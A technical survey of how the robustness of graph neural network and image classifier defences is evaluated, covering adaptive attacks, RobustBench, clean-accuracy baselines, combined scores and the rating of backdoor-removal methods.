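The gain over vanilla, A, is the difference between two measured accuracies, each of which depends on how effective the attack on that model was. If the attack suits the vanilla model better than the defended one, A is too large. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, looked for this problem in research on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They built a separate attack for each of seven published defences and found that most gave little or no improvement over an undefended network.

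### Attacks that change edges

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, such as scientific papers and the citations that link them. A graph neural network gives each node a label, such as a paper's subject, based on the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The standard design is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which repeatedly takes a weighted average over each node's neighbourhood. An attacker can therefore change the label a paper receives by adding or removing edges, without changing the paper's own features.

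The attacker can change only a limited number of edges. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, and a poisoning attack changes it before training. A global attack targets accuracy on the whole test set at once, while a local attack targets a single node.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested all four combinations on two citation graphs. Cora ML has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and seven classes, and Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, 3,668 edges and six classes. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges, or about 760 on Cora ML. Local attacks could change up to twice as many edges as the target node had. The researchers repeated every test on five random data splits and used 120 target nodes per split for the local attacks.

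### A separate attack for each defence

The researchers sorted 49 published defences into three families by whether they clean up the graph, change the training or change the network's architecture. They chose seven defences before running any experiments, usually picking the most cited in a category. They left out adversarial training, partly because poisoning attacks against it need so much computing.

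| Defence | What it does | How the researchers adapted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Considered only edges that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified approximation | Swapped the approximation for a formula with usable gradients |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Attacked several copies trained from different random seeds |
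| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the node features | Fixed the randomness and started from a strong attack on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Let gradients through the filter and raised a constant to keep them stable |
| RGCN | Treats features as uncertain and plays down the most uncertain ones | Followed the gradient directly, changing one constant for poisoning |
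| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median | Measured distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge had a gradient |

These changes apply only while the attacker searches for harmful edges. The researchers then tested the complete, unmodified defence on the resulting graph.

SVD-GCN is a good example of why this work matters. It keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix **A**, the table that records which nodes share an edge. An ordinary attack wastes much of its budget on edges that the approximation removes, and the gradients through the approximation are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used

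LRA(**A** + δ**A**) ≈ LRA(**A**) + δ**A** ∘ **W**

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, δ**A** is the attacker's changes, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. **W** weights each possible edge by how much of it would survive the approximation. The edges that survive best tend to connect nodes that already have many neighbours, and the adapted attack adds edges of this kind. On Cora ML, changing 2% of the edges (about 100) brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%.

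A first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which did much less damage even though it changed edges fractionally, which the usual rules forbid.

### How much of the gain survived

Mujkanovic and colleagues also computed harmful edges for an ordinary GCN and then gave the altered graph to the defended network, the kind of test most designers of graph defences had relied on. The robustness score was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than in this test, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

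The gain over the vanilla GCN can shrink by far more than 40%, because the loss applies to the defence's whole score. Suppose the GCN scores 50 and a defence appears to score 75. If adapting the attack removes 40% of the defence's score and leaves the GCN's unchanged, the defence drops to 45, and a gain of 25 becomes a loss of 5. A defence with the average 40% drop would need to score at least 1.67 times as high as the GCN before the attack is adapted to match it afterwards.

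In the global tests, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML, so its advantage may not carry over to other graphs.

Most of the defences were too slow for large graphs, but the researchers tested a variant of Jaccard-GCN on a graph of about 170,000 papers. The variant resisted the transferred attack somewhat better than the GCN did, but was slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive attack. The test used only one random seed.

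### What makes a baseline comparison fair

Measured robustness is only an upper bound. Let s_D be the amount by which the measured accuracy of the defence exceeds what the best possible attack would leave, and let s_V be the same quantity for the vanilla model. Then

measured gain = true gain + s_D − s_V

If an attack is designed for the vanilla model, s_V is small but s_D may be large, and the difference makes the defence look stronger than it is. Running the same attack on both models doesn't solve this. A fair comparison needs s_D and s_V to be about equal, so each model should face the strongest attack that anyone can devise against it with similar effort.

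The black-box experiments on image classifiers only partly met this condition. The buffer zone defence did well against substitute attacks but badly against boundary attacks, so its s_D was large.

The baseline also needs to be tuned as carefully as the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the GCN and the defences, for example by giving the GCN 64 hidden units instead of 16. Otherwise, a defence could have received credit for better settings that would have helped an ordinary network just as much.

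The attacks on the GCN were probably still stronger than those on the seven defences, because several research groups had developed attacks specifically for the GCN, whereas the attacks on the defences were new. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore expect their estimate for the GCN to be closer to the truth than those for the defences. If so, the remaining gains for GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC are somewhat too high.

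Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a transferred attack is still informative if the real attacker knows nothing about the defence. The gain then applies only to such an attacker.

### Whether a combined score would change the verdict

The robustness score in this study already includes clean accuracy. For global attacks, the researchers plot accuracy on the test set against the share of edges changed, always using the most damaging attack they have. They measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the edges altogether:

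RAUC = ∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a_MLP) db

Here c(b) is accuracy when the attacker changes a share b of the edges, and a_MLP is the accuracy of the simple network. The area stops at b₀, where the two are equal, because beyond that point a user would do better to ignore the graph. The researchers rescale the result so that 0% matches the simple network and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout.

RAUC falls sharply when clean accuracy drops. Suppose two models each lose 2 points of accuracy for every 1% of edges changed, but one starts at 84% and the other at 80%, and the simple network scores 60%. The areas before rescaling are 24 × 12 / 2 = 144 and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100. Starting 4 points lower reduces the score by 31%, although both models lose accuracy at the same rate under attack. δ would differ by only 4 points at any budget where both models are still above 60%.

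δ would not rescue the defences that did worse than the GCN. The global curves show accuracy under attack, and at any given budget a defence that is below the GCN on this measure also has a worse δ. The gain A might be kinder to a defence that had lost clean accuracy.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. Part of this correlation is built into the score, since a curve that starts higher usually has more area under it. They also chose settings that kept clean accuracy from falling, and they don't rule out that stronger defences might bring the trade-off back.

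### Averaging over attacks or taking the worst

DeepSec (Ling et al., 2019) is a platform for comparing attacks and defences for image classifiers. It reports how much each defence changes the original model's clean accuracy, which is γ with the sign reversed, and measures security by averaging the defence's results over many attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected to the averaging and to testing defences with attacks computed on the undefended model.

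This two-attack example, with invented defence accuracies, illustrates the problem with the average:

| Model | Weak attack | Strong attack | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Defence X | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Defence Y | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 45% |

X has the higher mean and Y has the higher minimum. An attacker who can choose will use the strong attack, so Y is safer. The mean also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. Adding another weak attack with the same results would raise X's mean to 70% and Y's to only 55%, without making either defence safer.

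The order of the calculation also affects a gain score. If the evaluator takes each model's worst result and then subtracts, X gains 20 points and Y gains 45. If the evaluator subtracts under each attack and then takes the smallest gain, X still gains 20 points but Y gains only 10, because the vanilla model was already fairly safe from the weak attack. Finding the worst attack on each model before subtracting avoids this error, even when the two models have different worst attacks.

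Carlini's real example was NAT, a weaker form of adversarial training that had the highest average security in DeepSec's CIFAR-10 results. Other researchers had found Madry's adversarial training more accurate under actual attacks. Averaging may not be the only reason for this reversal, because Carlini also found errors in DeepSec's version of Madry's method. For example, Ling and colleagues had trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 83.

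Carlini also objected to how DeepSec chose which images to count. DeepSec reported that a one-step attack called LLC had a 39% success rate against adversarial training, while its repeated version, ILLC, had only 16.3%. But Ling and colleagues had reused only the images that already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

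DeepSec's results also lacked error bars. Carlini ran DeepSec's implementation of the fast gradient sign method 16 times and got success rates with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so two runs could easily differ by 10 points by chance.

### The reply from DeepSec's developers

The developers answered on GitHub, where Carlini had posted the objections separately. In the discussion under *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), they agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that practical security is often relative. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe from every attack. Carlini replied that accuracy under the worst attack already allows relative comparisons. Madry's model kept roughly 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a pixel cap of 0.031, while the PixelDefend defence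 kept 9%.

The developers' argument has some merit if attackers use a known mixture of methods. In the example above, X is the better choice when more than about 42% of attacks are weak. But the weights in a benchmark average don't reflect how often attackers use each method.

The developers also defended the replayed attacks in the discussion under *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019). They had stated in their paper that the attacker does not know about the defence. They added that an adaptive attack's quality depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. This is true, and it also limits the results for graph defences. But a weak attack can only make a defence look better than it is, so being unable to prove that an attack is the best does not justify using one built for a different model.

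Carlini compared replaying the attacks to running existing malware on a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but only because nobody had rewritten it for that computer. Carlini accepted that such a test measures transfer and asked DeepSec's developers to describe their conclusions as being about transfer. A conference speaker had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

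### Later tests of graph defences

A much larger evaluation seems at first to contradict the finding about graph defences. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six datasets. They attacked only nodes that the model had labelled correctly, so their misclassification rates are attack success rates. These are the results for evasion attacks that change a single edge, taking the most successful attack on each model:

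| Graph | Success against GCN | Success against GNNGuard | Gain for GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1% | 8.4% | 23.7 points |
| Citeseer | 34.5% | 4.7% | 29.9 points |

These gains are large, but the attackers computed their changes on a fixed substitute model, whichever network they were attacking. Ngo and colleagues chose this set-up because real attackers may not know which defence they face, and they did not study attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

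They did run one gradient attack directly against the defended models, and it made only a marginal difference. That isn't strong evidence that GNNGuard would survive an adaptive attack, since Mujkanovic and colleagues had to alter its filter and a numerical constant during the search to get useful gradients. The new figures are evidence of protection against an attacker who doesn't know about GNNGuard and can change one edge, so they don't overturn the earlier result.

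Ngo and colleagues also found that the choice of target nodes strongly affects an attack's success. Many earlier evaluations included too few nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack when the number of changed edges is fixed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such difference in difficulty when they let the number of changed edges grow in proportion to the node's number of neighbours. Gains measured under these two limits are therefore hard to compare.

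Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. If one of these graphs wipes out a defence's gain, the defence is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a new defence faces only transferred attacks, which were built against other models, and in 15 of 16 comparisons the most effective attack was the one built for the defence in question. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs made to break it. Researchers still use the collection. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes about 2,700 of these graphs as a minimal standard for judging a defence under adaptive attack.

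## The robustness leaderboard and the missing undefended model

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers that runs the same strong attacks on every model and ranks the models by accuracy under attack. It is designed to avoid the weak or mismatched attacks that had made many graph defences look stronger than they were. The leaderboard also lists clean accuracy, but it includes very few undefended classifiers. A reader can see that a defended network labels 87% of clean images correctly, but not how many the same network would label correctly without the defence.

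### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker and has a separate track for each combination of dataset and attack limit. The ℓ∞ tracks cap the change to each pixel value at 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10 caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 0.5.

The standard test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The other two are FAB, a targeted attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, a black-box method. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks.

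The resulting score is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly. Clean errors count as failures, so the score is p_d × D. It ranks models in the same order as δ does when the vanilla classifier is fixed.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is zero
- classifiers that behave randomly
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image

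Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the classifier much safer, and that each one needs a custom attack to test it properly. The rules exclude BaRT, MulDef and the BARZ versions that choose networks at random. The definition of a successful attack also doesn't cover null labels, so no buffer zone defence can earn credit on the leaderboard for rejecting an attacked image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for these defences.

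k-WTA, which did worse than no defence in *Beware the Black-Box*, does appear on the leaderboard. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack brought this down to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one brought it down to 7.4%. A black-box attack shouldn't do better than white-box attacks if the gradients are useful. AutoAttack therefore now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks.

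If another attack does more damage than AutoAttack, the leaderboard uses the lower figure. This matters for MeanSparse, an operation that researchers add to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 include three networks with and without it:

| Network | AutoAttack: original | AutoAttack: with MeanSparse | Lowest known: original | Lowest known: with MeanSparse |
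|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.66% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse always adds between 1.0 and 2.1 points. The lower figures come from an attack that replaces the operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and under it all three networks do slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. A standard suite therefore cannot replace an adaptive attack, even for defences that meet the leaderboard's rules.

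The current leader on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse. It has 93.68% clean accuracy, and its training set included 300 million synthetic images. Madry's adversarial training, from 2018, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under attack. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, but researchers have kept publishing new methods since, so the top entry may not be the best result achieved so far.

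*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because its changes are so large that simple detectors catch almost all of the altered images. The objection is fair for a system that has a detector, and it exposes a gap in the leaderboard, which leaves out rejection. But the attack wasn't designed to evade those detectors, so the near-perfect detection rates are upper limits.

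### The cost against different references

Croce and colleagues noted that every highly robust CIFAR-10 model still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than normally trained ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set out to measure this loss for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench tracks. The measure is

Δ_clean = (clean accuracy of the defended model) − (clean accuracy of a reference model)

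This is the clean-accuracy drop γ with its sign reversed, if the reference is the vanilla version of the defended model. For many of the 186 models, nobody has published a vanilla version's accuracy, so Bunzel used several references.

The best and median references come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The same-year reference is the best accuracy that anyone had published by the end of the defended model's publication year. The matched reference is an undefended network with the same architecture or a similar one. These are the mean gaps in percentage points:

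| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against best | Against median | Against same-year best | Against matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

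The best undefended accuracies are 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Matching by year makes almost no difference because the CIFAR records date from 2020 or earlier and most of the ImageNet models appeared after the 2022 record. The median matters much more on ImageNet, where the published results range from 38.1% to 91.0% and include systems that learned from only a few examples.

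The ten most robust models on each track are closer to the best reference, but still average 5.7 to 21.2 points below it. Bunzel writes that the gap has narrowed over time. The yearly averages support this for ImageNet, where the gap to the same-year best fell from 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 6.4 points in 2018, 14.9 in 2020 and 8.1 in 2024. Defended models improved over those six years, but the undefended record also rose, from 93.57% to 99.50%.

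Each reference suits a different purpose. A company choosing a classifier could install the best undefended model it can afford to run, so the gap between that model and a defended one is close to what it would give up by choosing the defended one. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs the matched reference, because the best undefended models also differ from the defended one in size, design and training data.

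### One model, five baselines

MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track shows how much depends on this choice. It labels 95.51% of clean images correctly. Five possible references give these gaps:

| Reference | Its clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best undefended model, overall and for the same year | 99.50% | −3.99 |
| Median undefended model | 98.90% | −3.39 |
| WideResNet-28-10, from the original architecture paper | 96.00% | −0.49 |
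| WideResNet-40-8, Bunzel's stand-in | 95.34% | +0.17 |
| WideResNet-28-10, from RobustBench | 94.78% | +0.73 |

In Bunzel's matched comparison, the defence appears to raise accuracy slightly, but the undefended reference is a stand-in because nobody has published an undefended accuracy for WideResNet-70-16. The numbers in these names are the network's depth and width, so the stand-in is shallower and half as wide. It also scores lower than the published WideResNet-28-10, and using that network instead would turn the small gain into a small loss. Two versions of WideResNet-28-10 differ by 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between the defended model and the stand-in.

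On the RobustBench project page, Croce and colleagues list three ℓ2 models with accuracies above 95.34%, all using the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. This contradicts Bunzel's statement that only two defended models exceed their matched references, one on this track and one on ImageNet. Of the nine ℓ2 models with a published accuracy for the same architecture, none reaches its reference.

### Problems with the stand-ins

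Bunzel found a matched reference for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these references are stand-ins, which the paper calls proxy matches. Leaving them out changes the mean gap from −7.6 to −7.9 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track and from −3.5 to −4.0 on the ℓ2 track. On CIFAR-100, where 28 of the 38 references are stand-ins, leaving them out shrinks the gap from −17.5 to −14.0.

At least some of the CIFAR-100 difference looks like a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its stand-in. The robust model's clean accuracy is 75.13%, so the stand-in's must be 95.34%, exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, implies the same stand-in accuracy. That accuracy isn't plausible for this network on CIFAR-100, where the published WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75%. Using 80.75% for the six WideResNet-70-16 models would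 change the mean gap to about −15.2 and reduce the 20.21-point gap to 5.6 points. The −14.0 from direct matches is therefore the better estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

Bunzel counts all the ImageNet references as direct matches, although several of the defended networks have a modified design and were matched to the closest standard one. Bunzel also chose the original training recipes for the ImageNet references over later, improved ones. A defended network may have benefited from newer training methods, in which case the measured gap understates the accuracy lost to the defence. Extra data has the same effect. Many of the leading CIFAR models, unlike their references, learned from tens of millions of synthetic images.

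Some statements in the paper also conflict with its tables. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but their mean is 87.5%. In the text, the smallest ImageNet gap, 1.02 points, is attributed to a ConvNeXt-B model, but that number matches MixedNUTS, whose clean accuracy is 81.48%. The tables are more reliable, since their highest and lowest values generally match RobustBench's accuracies.

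Training an undefended twin of each model would remove most of these problems. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of XCiT, a transformer-based network design. The undefended twins scored 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on ImageNet, and the defended versions score 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% on RobustBench. Adversarial training thus lowered accuracy by 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points. The paper describes the loss as roughly 10%, which is right as a proportion of the original accuracy. The three defended networks are 17 to 19 points behind the best undefended ImageNet model, so only about half of that gap comes from adversarial training. The losses are close to Bunzel's matched ImageNet average of 8.5 points, which suggests that the average is sound despite the imperfect matches.

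### Cost and benefit need different baselines

VanillaBench and *Beware the Black-Box* both compare a defended classifier with a vanilla one. VanillaBench compares them on clean images, which shows how much accuracy the defence loses. The gain A in *Beware the Black-Box* compares them under attack, which shows how much accuracy the defence adds. A defence can lose a lot of accuracy on clean images and add a lot under attack, or change little in either case.

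RobustBench can measure a defence's benefit without an undefended model because its attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list includes one undefended network, in last place, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. When the undefended model's accuracy under attack, V, is zero, the gain A equals the defended model's accuracy under attack, D. In the black-box tests, by contrast, V was as high as 98.6%.

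One undefended network is not enough, however, to measure how much clean accuracy a defence loses. The leading CIFAR-10 model scores 1.1 points below that 94.78% and has the higher overall accuracy once 1.5% of inputs are attacks. It scores 5.8 points below the 99.50% record, which raises the required attack share to 7.3%, assuming that the record-holder also scores zero under attack.

### Scores that merge the two accuracies

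Bunzel reports the loss in clean accuracy and the robust accuracy separately because "any scalarization hides information". Many pairs of accuracies do give the same total, which is a good reason for a benchmark to publish both numbers. But Bunzel also wants the results to help organisations decide whether to use a defended model, and an organisation choosing one model must weigh the two accuracies against each other.

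Papers on adversarial training often do this with a mean. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced the Harmonic Robustness Score for a model with clean accuracy C and accuracy under attack R:

H = 2CR / (C + R)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is very low. The 2020 paper also gives a version with an adjustable weight, but weights the two accuracies equally in its reported results. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the same formula under the name natural-robustness ratio. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) report both this score and the arithmetic mean.

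*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses a weighted sum of clean and adversarial accuracy, with a weight of 0.5 on each. This sum is the expected accuracy when half of all inputs are attacks. An undefended CIFAR-10 network in that paper scores 46.68% even though it misclassifies every input under AutoAttack, whereas the harmonic mean of its two accuracies would be zero.

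Three models from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard show how the scores differ. "Wang" is a WideResNet-70-16 trained adversarially with 50 million extra synthetic images. MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing each combine a robust network with a second, more accurate one. The means are calculated from RobustBench's figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
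| Wang | 75.22% | **42.66%** | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | **62.4** | **55.6** |
| Adaptive Smoothing | **85.21%** | 38.72% | 62.0 | 53.2 |

Wang comes first on accuracy under attack, which is the leaderboard's measure, second on the harmonic mean and last on the plain mean. Adaptive Smoothing comes last on accuracy under attack and on the harmonic mean, but is half a point from first on the plain mean. MixedNUTS comes first on both means because its accuracy under attack is less than a point below Wang's and its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher.

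MixedNUTS has the highest weighted sum of the three when accuracy under attack has between 41% and 90% of the weight. Adaptive Smoothing is best below that range and Wang above it. Someone who knows roughly how often attacks occur can use these limits to choose between the three, instead of accepting the equal weights that the papers use.

The harmonic mean has no such interpretation, because its weights change from model to model. A small rise in R increases H by (C/R)² times as much as an equal rise in C. For Wang, a point of accuracy under attack counts as much as about 3.1 points of clean accuracy. The figure is 4.8 for Adaptive Smoothing and 1.6 for the leading CIFAR-10 model. The score therefore puts more weight on accuracy under attack when a model resists attacks poorly, whether or not the model's owner expects more attacks.

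The name "natural-robustness ratio" is also misleading, since the score isn't a ratio of the two accuracies and doesn't measure balance alone. The 2024 paper says that a low value suggests a model might favour one accuracy over the other, but a low value can also mean that the model is poor at both. A model with 50% on both is balanced and scores 50, while one with 90% and 60% scores 72.

### What a Pareto frontier can decide

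A Pareto comparison avoids having to weight the two accuracies. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the frontier consists of Wang, MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing. For each of the other 35 models, there is a model that is more accurate both on clean images and under attack, so there is no reason to choose any of the 35 if only these two accuracies matter.

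The frontier doesn't rank the three models that remain, so choosing among them takes a weight, an attack share or a minimum requirement, such as 80% clean accuracy, which would rule out Wang. A model can be on the frontier without being the best choice for any attack share, as M-PGD was in Goodfellow's comparison of three ImageNet classifiers.

Measurement errors can change which models are on the frontier. The CIFAR-100 network with MeanSparse would have been on it, with the highest accuracy under attack, based on its AutoAttack result, but its result under the adapted attack ruled it out. Wang's lead of 0.86 points over MixedNUTS under attack is not much larger than the sampling error for 10,000 test images. If a repeat test reversed that lead, MixedNUTS would beat Wang on both accuracies.

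The choice of undefended models also affects the comparison. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy (95.19%) than RobustBench's undefended network (94.78%). On ImageNet, ten defended models have higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's undefended ResNet-50. Someone who looked only at the leaderboard could conclude that robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. Adding the best undefended models from VanillaBench puts an undefended model back on the frontier in both cases.

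Any score that rises with both accuracies will place a model below a rival that beats it on both. The two means and δ do this. The gain over vanilla does not, because with V at zero it equals R / C, which falls as clean accuracy rises. The 92nd model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list is a small network designed so that its robustness can be proved. It has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% under attack, so its A is 73.0 points. Adaptive Smoothing has 95.23% and 68.06%, so its A is 71.5. Ranking by A would put the small network ahead of a model that beats it by 50 points on clean images and 35 points under attack, and move it from 92nd place to about 10th.

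### A trend as the baseline

VanillaBench compares a defended model with a single reference at a time. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) instead fitted a trend to many undefended models. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 78 of which had no special robustness training. They focused mainly on natural changes, such as new photographs of the same kinds of objects or neighbouring frames of a video.

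Ordinary models that do better on the standard test set also tend to do better on the changed images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the trend fits almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore define two measures. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ accuracy on the changed images, and β(x) the acc₂ that the trend predicts for an ordinary model whose acc₁ is x. Then

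- effective robustness: ρ = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))
- relative robustness: τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model f after a robustness method has changed it

Relative robustness compares a model with its own undefended version, much as A does, but it counts clean errors. Effective robustness compares the model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network scores 60% on the changed images and its defended version scores 52%. The defence also lowers standard accuracy, and ordinary networks with that lower accuracy score 45% on the changed images. Relative robustness is then −8 points and effective robustness is +7.

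Taori and colleagues found this pattern when they tested adversarially trained models on video clips, counting the worst prediction among about 20 neighbouring frames. On one set of clips, average effective robustness was +6.7 points, but average relative robustness for the ResNet-50 models was −8.5. On another set, the figures were +4.9 and −0.7. Adversarial training had made the networks more stable than expected from their standard accuracy, but on average an undefended ResNet-50 got more of the difficult frames right.

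A useful method should therefore improve both measures, as Taori and colleagues recommend. Effective robustness alone can favour a model that is worse on both test sets. In their example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% counts as more robust than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The comparison helps a researcher who wants to know whether a method does anything besides change standard accuracy, but not someone choosing between these two models.

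The trend is of little use for strong white-box attacks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that robustness to adversarial examples doesn't follow a linear trend, because ordinary models have almost no robustness while several defences have a good deal. On RobustBench, β would be about zero at every level of clean accuracy, so effective robustness would rank the models in the same order as the leaderboard.

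A trend fitted to undefended networks might be more useful for the black-box attacks in *Beware the Black-Box*, where these networks keep some of their accuracy. It could show, for example, whether ComDefend's gain is larger than one would expect from a deeper ordinary network. Fitting the trend would require attacking many undefended networks, but Mahmood and colleagues used one for each dataset.

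The evaluator would still have to choose which ordinary models define the trend. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fitted separate trends to models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs, and the two trends differed. A model can therefore appear robust compared with one trend and ordinary compared with the other, just as MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 appears to gain or lose clean accuracy depending on the reference used.

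## Backdoor removal and a score that uses both ideas

The attacks on image classifiers described so far start after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the network learns a hidden rule, such as "label any picture with this small square in the corner as a truck". The network behaves normally unless a picture contains the trigger, which here is the square. Researchers often score backdoor removal methods with a number that combines the gain over no defence with the loss of clean accuracy.

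### Planting and removing a backdoor

BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, pastes a fixed pattern onto a small share of the training pictures and changes their labels to the attacker's target class. Later attacks use triggers that are harder to see, such as WaNet's slight warping of the picture. Some attackers can only tamper with the data, while others control the whole training process and then offer the finished network for download.

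Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a network after training. The defender typically has the infected network and a small set of clean pictures, often 5% of the size of the training set. Fine-tuning continues the training on these clean pictures in the hope that the network stops responding to the trigger. Pruning removes the neurons that seem to respond to the trigger, and many defences combine it with fine-tuning.

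The attack success rate in this field is the share of triggered pictures that receive the target label, excluding pictures that belong to the target class. It differs slightly from α because it includes pictures that the network misclassifies even without the trigger. It also counts only errors that produce the target label. If the target is "truck" and the repaired network labels a triggered cat as a frog, the attack counts as a failure even though the label is wrong.

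### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, together with a defence called FT-SAM. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that makes larger changes to neurons with large weights, which tend to be the ones involved in the backdoor. The rating is

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

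Here ΔASR is the fall in attack success and ΔACC is the fall in clean accuracy. Both compare the repaired network with the infected one, which serves as the undefended, or vanilla, classifier. If both are positive, ΔASR is the gain over vanilla, A, and ΔACC is the clean-accuracy drop, γ. The rating is then (A − γ + 1) / 2.

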